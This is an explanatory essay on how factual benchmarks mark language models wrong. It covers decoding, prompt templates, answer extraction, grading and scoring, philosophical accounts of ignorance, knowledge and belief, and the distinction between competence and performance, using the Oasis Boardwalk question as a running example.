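# What a wrong benchmark answer shows about whether a language model knows a fact

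## How a benchmark turns a fact into a right or wrong mark

Researchers measure how much a language model knows with factual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. A model gets a wrong mark when its answer disagrees with the recorded one. Sometimes this happens because the model doesn't know the fact, as readers tend to conclude. But the model's answer is only one of several steps between a fact and a mark, and a fault at any other step can produce a wrong mark for a fact the model knows. An evaluator has to rule out those faults before concluding that the model doesn't know the fact.

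Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The correct answer is Oasis, who first performed at the Manchester club in August 1991. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example of an error whose cause can't be determined from the mark alone. The test concerns what the model has stored, not what it could find with a search engine.

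### How a language model produces an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a large language model as a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next word. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. To write an answer, a program picks one token, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

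A network's parameters are the numbers that turn its input into probabilities. Gemma 3, an open family of models among those Calderon and colleagues tested, comes in sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a very large body of text. If the trained model holds the fact about Oasis, it holds it as a disposition to put a high probability on "Oasis" when given suitable text, rather than as a row in something like a table. Whether the model counts as holding the fact therefore depends a good deal on what text counts as suitable.

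Probabilities still leave the choice of token open. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can bring a different answer on each run. The lecture slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give the usual formula for the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how far the draw spreads. If the network assigns token *w* the score *s(w)*, then

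P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the favourites.

In an invented example, a model at temperature 1 gives the correct answer, "Oasis", a probability of 50%, "Happy Mondays" 30% and "James" 20%, with each name treated as a single token. An answer sampled at this temperature is wrong half the time. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "Oasis" rises to about 66%, and under greedy decoding the answer is always right. A second model has the first two probabilities swapped. For that model, greedy decoding gives "Happy Mondays" on every run, while sampling at temperature 1 still gives "Oasis" 30% of the time. Whether either model knows the fact depends on how "knows" is defined, but the mark depends on the decoding as well as the parameters.

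In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1. The more often a model repeated its most frequent answer to a question, the more likely that answer was to be correct. A benchmark that takes one response per question doesn't measure how often a model repeats an answer.

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text that the next token depends on, so anything it writes before its answer can change the answer. This preliminary text is called thinking, whether the model writes it in response to a prompt ("think step by step") or because it was trained to. A model that thinks about the Oasis question may first write a few lines about Manchester clubs and the bands that rehearsed in them. Those lines may raise the probability of "Oasis", but they may also raise the probability of "Happy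 Mondays", a band that often played the Boardwalk.

### The Oasis question, from fact to mark

A benchmark's makers take each fact from a source, and sources can disagree. One date given for this gig is 14 August 1991, but Radio X's *Liam Gallagher* (2020) gives 18 August. If the makers asked for the date and had copied the wrong one, a model that gave the right date would be marked wrong. Asking for the band's name is safer, because the accounts agree on it.

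Next the makers turn the fact into a question and record an answer key, the answer that will count as correct. The question, its prompt, its key and the rule for grading it make up one item. For SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, Wei and colleagues required wording that allows only one answer. For example, a question about where two people met had to use "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". They kept a question only if a second person, answering independently, gave the same answer.

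The Oasis question might not satisfy such rules. Sheffield also had a venue called the Boardwalk, and the Clash played their first gig there when it was called the Black Swan. A model that answers "the Clash" may hold the fact about Oasis too but have read the question in an unintended way, and its answer is still marked wrong.

How questions are selected also affects what a wrong mark shows. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. This filter selects for hard facts, but before any later checking it also selects for defective questions, because those produce wrong marks too. In its test of stored knowledge, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instead requires Wikipedia to explicitly support every answer, so that each fact was probably in the model's training data. A wrong mark on this test is therefore less likely to mean that the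 fact was missing from training, although a model can still fail to store a fact it was trained on.

All of these are closed-book questions, meaning that the model must answer from its parameters, without documents or search. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which contrasted the task with the usual practice at the time of giving the model an article that contains the answer or letting it retrieve one. A multiple-choice question can also be asked without documents, but it lists the right answer among others (say Oasis, Happy Mondays, James and the Stone Roses), and the model only has to pick a letter. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* avoids yes/no questions because a model can guess the answers.

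The evaluator then places the question in a template, the fixed wording and layout that surround every question in a run. Even a short template, such as an instruction to respond only with the answer, can have a very large effect. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which runs a revised, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, used the bare question as its template until August 2026. With that template, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku could therefore score at most 18%, regardless of which facts were stored in its parameters.

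Epoch AI then compared nine candidate instructions, along with the bare question, on 12 models and adopted one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Across the models it re-evaluated, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Fewer refusals do not by themselves show more knowledge, because a forced guess can be wrong. But if a model declined under the old template and would have written "Oasis" under the new one, it was marked wrong for a reason other than ignorance.

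Once the template is set, the model generates its response, which can be marked wrong because of chance in sampling. Calderon and colleagues collected eight responses to each question at temperature 1 instead of relying on one.

Many evaluations grade only the answer that a program extracts from the response, particularly when the model has been thinking at length. In *Cortex* (2026), for example, the grader receives the question, the key and the extracted answer. The template may require the model to finish with the word "Answer:" and its choice, and the program searches for that word. If the model ends with a sentence correctly naming Oasis but omits "Answer:", a strict extractor returns nothing, and the grader never receives the correct name. The same thing happens in a multiple-choice run when the model writes "Oasis" and the program is looking for a letter.

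The grader compares the extracted answer with the key. A simple program may check whether the two strings match, but the grader is now more often another language model with written rules. Under those rules, a response that contains the right name can still get a wrong mark. Wei and colleagues count an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the key in any way, even with a hedge, so "Oasis, and I think Happy Mondays too, but I'm not sure" gets a wrong mark. Such a rule prevents a model from getting a right mark by listing every band it can. But it also makes the mark depend on whether the model commits to an answer, as well as whether it has the answer.

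### Responses that are not correct

The last step turns the grader's label into a mark, which loses most of the detail. At least four kinds of response to the Oasis question would not count as correct. The model may give a wrong answer, such as "Happy Mondays". It may refuse, as in one of Wei and colleagues' examples, where the model tells the user to look it up online. It may write "I don't know". Or its response may be unreadable, either because it was cut off at the length limit or because the program can't extract an answer from its format.

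Only the wrong answer gives an alternative to Oasis, and the model might not repeat it on a second run. A refusal may reflect a general habit from training that is unrelated to this fact. The model generates "I don't know" token by token, like any other response, and a change of template can replace it with a name, so it is weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears. An unreadable response is better evidence of a problem with the length limit or the extractor than of a gap in the model's knowledge.

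Grading schemes separate these cases to different degrees. SimpleQA labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The prompt in *Cortex* uses one label, NOT_ATTEMPTED, for professed ignorance, refusals and answers too vague to make a claim. Calderon and colleagues use four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at another level of detail) and "other", which includes "I don't know".

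How a benchmark then scores these labels matters more. Epoch AI's headline score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" lowers it as much as a wrong answer like "Happy Mondays". Calderon and colleagues drop the partial and "other" responses and compute accuracy over the rest, so "I don't know" doesn't affect the score.

The percentage of correct answers doesn't show how many of the remaining questions a model got wrong and how many it left unattempted. In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 90.5% incorrectly, and left 0.9% unattempted. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and left 75.3% unattempted.

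Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual benchmark revised in October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Correct answers raise the net score, incorrect ones lower it and refusals count as zero. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as its scale from −100 to 100 suggests, then about 12% of the answers were incorrect and the other 9% or so were partial answers or no attempt. The 21% not marked correct shouldn't be read as facts that the model lacks, and the 12% marked incorrect need examination too.

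Scoring can also change a model's responses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *p* points and declining earns nothing. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), so it should answer only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty it should always guess, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) criticizes most benchmarks for scoring this way. The threshold is 50% when *p* = 1 and 90% when *p* = 9, a value that Wei and colleagues discuss. A model that would produce "Oasis" seven times in ten should, with the same parameters, answer when *p* = 1 and decline when *p* = 9, provided that the template states the penalty or training has instilled the corresponding caution.

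### The order of the checks

Before testing anything, an evaluator who sees a wrong mark on the Oasis question has to decide what "does not know" means and how far one wrong answer should lower the estimated probability that the model knows the fact. It then makes sense to start by reading the key, the full response and the grader's label, because this requires no new run of the model and may show that the mark is mistaken. The response, together with any thinking the evaluator can read, may also show that the model answered a different question, perhaps the one about Sheffield.

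If the answer is still marked wrong, the evaluator can ask for the same fact in other words, from the other direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?), or as a multiple-choice question, or let the model think before it answers. It is worth examining the probabilities the model gives to "Oasis" and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output, only after that. Outsiders don't have that access to many commercial models. If none of these methods finds the fact, that is still weaker than positive evidence that the fact is absent, which the evaluator has to gather separately. To explain a benchmark's whole score rather than one mark, an evaluator can run the same checks on a sample of its errors.

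## What it means to say that a model is ignorant of a fact

Suppose that an evaluator has checked the key and the grading, and the model really did answer "Happy Mondays" to the Oasis question. Whether the model is ignorant of the fact depends on what ignorance is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most take it to be the absence of knowledge. Others take it to be the absence of true belief, and a more recent proposal adds that an ignorant person must also have failed as an inquirer. Philosophers developed these accounts for people, but which account we adopt also affects whether some ordinary kinds of wrong answers from a language model count as ignorance.

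### Lack of knowledge or lack of true belief

Le Morvan (2013), in *Why the Standard View of Ignorance Prevails*, defends the most common account of ignorance, the Standard View, on which being ignorant of a fact is simply not knowing it. Most philosophers think that knowing a fact requires a true belief acquired in a suitable way, so on this view someone who is right by luck is still ignorant.

Peels, in *Ignorance Is Lack of True Belief* (2011), argues instead for a New View, on which any true belief removes ignorance, however the person came by it. In his first example, someone looks at a clock that has always been reliable but stopped exactly 24 hours ago, and correctly believes that it is 3 p.m. Most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time, but Peels finds it implausible to call the person ignorant of it. His second example is a much worse-founded belief. Jim, a truck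 driver in Miami, is convinced against all the evidence that he will be the next president of the United States, and so believes that the next president lives in Miami. The winner is a member of Congress who does live there. Peels holds that Jim is not ignorant of this one fact, though he is ignorant of many related facts, such as who will win. If neither person is ignorant of the fact in question, then no one whose true belief is of intermediate quality should count as ignorant either.

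Le Morvan replies that this begs the question, since a defender of the Standard View will say that Jim and the clock-reader are both ignorant. Le Morvan also offers a case against the New View. In 1695 a man trips and bumps his head, and the injury leaves him believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody proved until 1995. On the New View, the bump ended his ignorance that the theorem is true. A reviewer whose comment Le Morvan prints accepted this result, and suggested that the man was ignorant only of related truths, such as why the theorem holds. Intuitions about the word "ignorant" don't seem to settle the case, as Peels had expected might happen.

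Peels therefore adds an argument about excuses. Philosophers since Aristotle have widely accepted that blameless ignorance at least partly excuses a wrong act. A demolition company director who knocks down an old barn that is a historical monument has an excuse if he blamelessly believed that it was not a monument, but not if he correctly believed that it was one without knowing it. The Standard View counts true belief without knowledge as ignorance, so it implies that some blameless ignorance is no excuse. Le Morvan answers that ignorance excuses only the acts to which it is relevant, so ignorance about a barn would not excuse an assassination. That is right, but Le Morvan defines relevant ignorance as ignorance that provides an excuse, which makes the principle nearly circular. This exchange therefore seems to favour the New View.

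For a benchmark, the dispute matters mostly for answers marked correct. Suppose that a model answers "Oasis" only because Oasis is the most famous band from Manchester in that period. If this counts as a true belief, the model is not ignorant on the New View. On the Standard View, it is still ignorant, because it reached the answer without using any information about the Boardwalk. Peels and Blaauw note in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance* that intermediate accounts are also possible, such as one that defines ignorance as the lack of a reliably formed true belief.

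Le Morvan attributes part of the disagreement to an ambiguity between propositional ignorance, which is failing to grasp a claim at all, and factive ignorance, which is failing to know that the claim is true. Le Morvan's two-year-old son had both kinds of ignorance about the claim that 21 is divisible by 7. Anyone who believes a claim must have grasped it, so the clock-reader has no propositional ignorance about the time, and Le Morvan suspects that this is why calling the clock-reader "ignorant" sounds wrong. Peels denies having confused the two, and doubts that propositional ignorance is a separate kind, because every case of ignorance can be described as missing some truth. Le Morvan's counterexample is Miguel, who knows that he is an American citizen and hasn't heard a false rumour that he is in the country illegally. Miguel is ignorant of the rumour, though it contains no truth for him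 to miss. Peels can reply that Miguel is missing the truth that the rumour is going round, but Le Morvan points out that Miguel is missing that truth because he hasn't heard the rumour.

It is useful to distinguish two kinds of ignorance in models, though a benchmark would mark both wrong. A model trained only on text from before 1991 would have no representation of the band Oasis, so no rewording of the question could draw out the fact. Another model might have a great deal of information about Oasis and about the Boardwalk and lack only the connection between them.

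The two philosophers also disagree about falsehoods. If B(p) means that a person believes p, then Peels's definition, in a later clarification that Le Morvan discusses, is

ignorant that p ⇔ p ∧ ¬B(p),

so nobody can be ignorant that p unless p is true. On the Standard View, ignorance that p is just not knowing p, and nobody can know a falsehood. Everyone is therefore ignorant that p whenever p is false, and Le Morvan accepts this. It has an odd consequence when the answer key is wrong. If Oasis first played on 14 August and the key gives 18 August, a model that answers "14 August" is, on the Standard View, ignorant that the gig took place on the 18th. So is everyone else, and nothing is missing from the model's knowledge.

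### Ignorance as a failing of inquiry

Pritchard (2021), in *Ignorance and Inquiry*, argues that both accounts leave out a normative condition. On his view, a person is ignorant of a truth only if their lack of knowledge (or of true belief, since the account can take either form) reveals an intellectual failing in them as an inquirer. No sensible person counts the grains of sand on a beach, and Pritchard sees no temptation to call people ignorant for not knowing the number. Historians don't know what Caesar ate for breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, but if no record of it exists, it again seems wrong to call them ignorant. An adult today who thinks the earth is flat is ignorant, but someone in the distant past who thought so was not, because they had no way to discover otherwise.

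Foti replies in *Philosophical Studies* that these examples may only show how people use the word "ignorant" in conversation. Calling someone ignorant implies a reproach, so it sounds odd when the person doesn't deserve one, even if it is true. This objection is serious because Pritchard's case rests largely on what sounds odd.

Vogt, reviewing *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance*, observes that speakers seldom call anyone ignorant of a single fact, such as whether Mary was at a party. They say that the person doesn't know it, and use "ignorant" for whole subjects, such as fashion or the history of slavery. After one wrong answer, an evaluator would likewise do better to say "the model doesn't know this" than to call the model ignorant, because the claim is narrower and carries no reproach.

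### Holding a false belief and having no view

Someone who is sure that Happy Mondays played their first gig at the Boardwalk and someone who has never thought about the club both lack the true belief, but they are in quite different states. In a later book, Peels distinguished six ways of lacking a true belief, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A person may disbelieve the truth, suspend judgement about it, or not have made up their mind. Or they may never have considered the matter, and on considering it would assent to the truth at once, need more evidence, or lack the concepts to think about it.

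One wrong answer can't show whether a model has something like a false belief or no settled answer at all. Suppose one model wrongly answers "Happy Mondays" on 98 runs out of 100, while another spreads its answers over thirty bands and gives "Happy Mondays" on six runs. If each is sampled once, both may give the same wrong answer. The first behaves like a person with a false belief and will mislead its users in the same way almost every time. The second has no settled answer. An evaluator who reports only that neither model knows the fact leaves out this difference, which a user would want to know.

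A further problem, which matters for multiple-choice questions, is whether someone who would accept a truth at once already believes it. Peels gives examples on both sides. Most adults surely believe that they are less than fifty feet tall, though few have ever considered it. But the logician Gottlob Frege held that every property determines a set. He would presumably have accepted Bertrand Russell's counterexample as soon as he thought of it, but he did not already believe it, or he would have given up the principle.

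### The unconfident examinee

Another problem arises if a person can know something without believing it. Colin Radford proposed such a case in 1966. Jean, a French Canadian, insists that he knows no English history and feels that he is guessing throughout a quiz on the subject. He gets five of ten answers right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I, and later supposes that he learned the date in some course. Radford thought that Jean knew the date but didn't believe it. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, and David Armstrong dismissed the case as too unclear to test a theory.

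Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, used five short stories to test whether people think someone can know a fact without believing it. They surveyed people on the campus of the University of Wisconsin at Madison. In one story, Kate has studied a date and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date, and writes the correct year, 1603, thinking that she is guessing. Each participant read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew the fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version. In Kate's case, 87% of those asked said she knew the date, and 37% of those asked said she believed it. Over all five stories the figures were 77% and 41%, and the difference was statistically significant in three of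 them.

One possible explanation is that people avoid "believes" when the stronger word "knows" applies. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this by having Kate write the wrong year, 1613, so that "knows" could not apply. Only 27% then said that she believed it, so the explanation looks doubtful. However, when asked whether Kate *thought* that the queen died in 1603, 77% said yes. The researchers suggest that some people took "think" to mean "guess" or "suspect". That is plausible, but the result still shows how much the answer depends on the verb.

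Their own explanation, which goes back to Gilbert Ryle, is that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to think and act accordingly. Kate had the capacity but lacked the tendency for a minute or so.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, agree that Kate knew the date but argue that she also believed it. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought that someone is consciously endorsing, from dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind for endorsement. People keep their dispositional beliefs while asleep. Kate's panic masked her dispositional belief without removing it, just as careful packing can stop a glass from breaking when struck without making the glass any less fragile.

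To test this, Rose and Schaffer asked each participant both questions. With the original story and wording, 18 of 35 people (51%) said that Kate knew but did not believe, and 10 (29%) said that she did both, which supports the earlier finding. They then added a note to the belief question explaining that Kate might still hold the information even if she couldn't access it, which comes close to supplying the answer. With this note, 28 of 46 people (61%) said that she both knew and believed, and 9 (20%) said that she knew but did not believe.

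A subtler version kept the question about Kate unchanged but first asked about Dave, who had studied just as hard and was sleeping through the exam. Most participants (83%) said Dave believed that the queen died in 1603. When they were then asked about Kate, 25 of 53 (47%) said she both knew and believed the date, while 10 (19%) still said she knew it but didn't believe it. This is better evidence that "believe" has an ordinary sense in which Kate believed the date. It doesn't show that this is the only proper sense, and fewer than half of the participants gave the answer that Rose and Schaffer predicted.

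In *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Ambardekar tries to rebuild Radford's case without panic or hidden memories. Saraswati's textbooks never state the year of the queen's death, but she works out 1603 from clues in them. She isn't quite certain of one step, the identity of the "Father of New France", so she suspends judgement and writes 1603 because she must write something. Conscious reasoning explains her answer, even though she doesn't accept its conclusion. Ambardekar stipulates that Saraswati's evidence is just sufficient for knowledge. A critic could reply that evidence too weak for a careful person to believe the conclusion is also too weak for knowledge. Language models that think before answering produce a similar pattern when they reason to the right name and then call it a guess.

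### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Much early research credited a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completed a single sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model can pass this test and then give a different city when the sentence is reworded. They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. In each definition that requires belief, a model believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, for instance "Oasis" compared with other bands. The comparison is needed because models give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence.

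- Consistent true belief, after Crispin Sartwell: p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false.
- Justified true belief, which they take from Robert Nozick: p is true, the model believes p, and there is a justification, such as sound reasoning steps or a training text that states p.
- Knowledge as a basic state, after Timothy Williamson: the model has p in its "knowledge bank". On the loosest reading, a model knows whatever it outputs, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using this definition.
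- Virtue, after Linda Zagzebski: p is true, and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth. Nobody has an agreed test for this.
- Predictive knowledge, after J. L. Austin: the model probably meets the standard of consistent true belief, both for p and for the relevant claims that follow from p.

Fierro and colleagues illustrated the differences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered that platypuses are mammals, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the standard of consistent true belief, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this on the justified definition, because it could explain the classification step by step, and on the predictive definition, because the conflicting generalisation about mammals is true most of the time. The consistency standard looks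 too severe, since plenty of people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they know.

The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know anything in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory, with 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists saying yes. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but higher scores would not persuade someone who doubts that a model has beliefs at all.

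That doubt has some force, because a high probability on "Oasis" is a disposition to write a word after certain text. If the preceding text is a short story in which Happy Mondays open the Boardwalk, the same parameters may favour "Happy Mondays". A novelist can write that sentence too while holding a separate view about what really happened, and it isn't obvious what in a model would correspond to that view. One natural answer is that a model has a belief if it gives the same answer across many wordings and relies on it when reasoning about other things. That answer fits the view that belief is a pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't meet Rose and Schaffer's definition. They define even dispositional belief as a readiness for conscious endorsement, so if models are not conscious, they have no beliefs of that kind.

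Applying the New View to models would then be pointless, because either a model is ignorant of every truth, including those it states correctly, or the word "ignorant" doesn't apply to it. Pritchard notes that both older accounts must be restricted to subjects capable of belief, because otherwise rocks would be ignorant of the second law of thermodynamics. Ryle's idea of knowledge as a capacity has an advantage here, since a capacity to get something right need not involve belief.

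### Four cases

In the first of four invented cases, a model shows no trace, on any test, of the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. A second model answers "Happy Mondays" when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, but "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis first played. A third answers "Oasis" to the first question but, when asked whether it is sure, says it was guessing and doesn't know. A fourth never produces "Oasis" unaided, but reliably picks it from a list, whatever the order of the options. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that models can have beliefs.

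| Account | No trace | Right on one question only | Right but disowned | Picked out, never produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard View, if stored information can be knowledge | Ignorant | Not ignorant, barring luck | Not ignorant, barring luck | Not ignorant, barring luck |
| New View, if stored information can be belief | Ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant |
| Either view, if belief must be steady | Ignorant | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline |
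| Normative account, if models do not inquire | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant |
| Consistent true belief | Does not know | Does not know | Depends on what it retracts | Does not know |
| Justified true belief | Does not know | Knows, if justified | Knows, if justified | Knows, if justified |
| Predictive knowledge | Does not know | Depends on related questions | Depends on related questions | Depends on related questions |

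On the normative account, a model with no trace of a fact is not ignorant of it, even though this looks like the easiest case of ignorance. A model does not choose its training text, and it can't look anything up on a closed-book question. If it is not an inquirer, it can't fail as one. Even if we treat it as an inquirer, it is in the same position as the ancient believer in a flat earth when its training text never contained the fact. All the accounts can still agree that this model doesn't know the fact.

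When the model is right on one question only, whether it knows the fact depends on how much consistency knowledge requires. If Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, then Oasis is a correct answer to the question about the club, and the model ranks another answer higher. It therefore fails the standard of consistent true belief, even though its two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since two bands could have played their first gigs at the same club. On the capacity account, one correct answer may be enough, provided that it wasn't luck. Rose and Schaffer's comparison with a masked disposition is less helpful here than it was with Kate, because her panic came from the situation and would pass, whereas a model that fails on the same wording every time, with nothing interfering, fails because of its own parameters.

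The disowned answer is much closer to Kate's. "I was guessing" describes how the model reached its answer and doesn't imply that the answer is false. The model would contradict itself if it said instead that Oasis first played somewhere else. Training or a template that encourages caution could also hide a model's knowledge of a fact, as panic did. Epoch AI's old bare-question template, under which Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most questions, may have done this. But if the model produces "Oasis" only by a chance draw, it neither knows nor believes the answer, and is ignorant on both the Standard View and the New View.

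Frege's example is relevant to a model that fails the open question but picks the right answer from a list. The list may bring out a connection the model had already stored, or it may lead the model to form a new belief, perhaps by eliminating the other bands. In the second case, the true belief is little evidence of the state the model was in when it failed the open question. The Standard and New Views also differ most clearly here. If the model chose "Oasis" only because the band is famous, it now has a true belief without knowledge, so it is still ignorant on the Standard View but not on the New View.

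An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what the model could and couldn't do. A fact is encoded if some test draws it out of the model's parameters or detects it there. A model recalls an encoded fact if it produces the fact when asked, without being shown it, and recognises the fact if it picks the correct answer from several options. The model that is right on one question has encoded the Oasis fact, unless it guessed, and recalls it under one wording but not another. The model that gives the answer and then rejects it has still recalled the fact, and the last model recognises the answer without recalling it. The evaluator has any reason to think the fact is absent only for the model in which no test finds a trace of it.

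## When failing a task counts against having an ability

Even if knowing a fact is just a capacity to get something right, a model with that capacity may still answer "Happy Mondays", because having a capacity doesn't guarantee success every time. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms for this gap in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of the language in actual situations. Performance depends on competence, but also on memory, attention and chance errors.

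The sentence "The song that the band that the club hired played was short" is grammatical, but most readers stumble over it because they have to keep two unfinished clauses in mind while reading a third. They can work it out with pencil and paper. "This is the club that hired the band that played the song" is just as many words but easier to read, because each new clause comes at the end. Chomsky attributes the difference to limited memory, which can handle any number of clauses added at the end of a sentence but not any number nested inside one another. A reader who fails on the nested sentence may still know the rule for relative clauses.

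Test performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student who cheats can pass without knowing the material and an anxious student can fail despite knowing it. The recent textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) warns that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity and that failing one doesn't prove its absence. A model that says "Oasis" only because Oasis is the most famous band from Manchester is like the student who cheats, and a model that knows the answer but declines to give it because the prompt template is badly chosen is like the anxious student.

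### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers who study models worry too much about models that pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, and too little about models that have the ability but fail. Psychologists who study people use the distinction between performance and competence to question both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study models use it almost exclusively to explain away successes. They suspect that these researchers reasonably want to resist anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting models with human qualities on thin evidence, but they think the result is a bias of its own.

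To avoid presupposing a human mind, they define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. One form of the bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failing a test of some competence always shows that the model lacks it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats models' failures as evidence against crediting them with robust moral competence. An evaluator can accept that inference without assuming that failure always shows a lack of competence.

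Millière and Rathkopf don't count studies to support "almost exclusively", and the imbalance may be shrinking now that textbooks warn against both errors. But their case against auxiliary oversight rests on three kinds of factor that can make a competent model fail, not on how common the error is.

**Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each sentence. Models often did better on the probability comparison. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from following grammar. Lampinen found a similar problem in an earlier study, in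 which people had beaten models on nested sentences rather like Chomsky's. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

**Computational bottlenecks** limit how much processing a model can do before it answers. The same model may fail a hard mathematics problem when it is allowed little thinking and solve it when it is allowed more. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing without producing text. They tested it on a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. When identifying what was too big, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

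**Mechanistic interference** happens when one process inside a network disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks developed a general method while they still held memorised answers to particular sums, and those answers hurt performance on new sums until later training removed them.

A model can also fail because of a limit on what it receives as input. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The paper compares this to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion from it about the model's ability to reason.

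The other form of anthropocentric bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, occurs when a model succeeds at a task but researchers deny its competence merely because it does the task differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network with a general method for addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way. A table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent, because it would be useless for any sum not in it.

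### What it means for a model to "try"

These examples show that failure can mislead, but they don't say what having a capability consists in. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition. They identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat everything else, including the template and the sampling method, as background conditions. In slightly simplified form, their conditional analysis is:

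Model M can do X ⇔ there are background conditions in which, reliably across questions, if M tries to do X, then M succeeds.

The clause about trying excludes coincidences. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. Without the clause, a prompt that gave away every answer would be enough to show that a model could add.

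A model "tries" to add, in this sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This requires no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test: the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the change doesn't matter, such as rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 fails the test, because it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. A model can try to add and still get the sum wrong, so the definition isn't circular.

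To apply the analysis, an evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. In an invented example, a model is given 200 sums, declines 160, and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is 19% over all the sums but 95% over those it attempted. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals, which seems right if the prompt template caused them. However, the model might have declined the sums it would have got wrong, in which case 95% greatly overstates its ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, but a better remedy is to find a template under which it attempts nearly all of them.

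The analysis also separates two ways a prompt can help. Worked examples may get a model to attempt the right task instead of another. On Harding and Sharadin's view, asking the model to think step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task.

### Masked abilities

Philosophers had tried a simpler conditional for people, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you intended to. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, explains why it fails. A swimmer with a cramp intends to swim and doesn't, but still has the ability. The cramp masks it, as Kate's panic masked hers in the exam.

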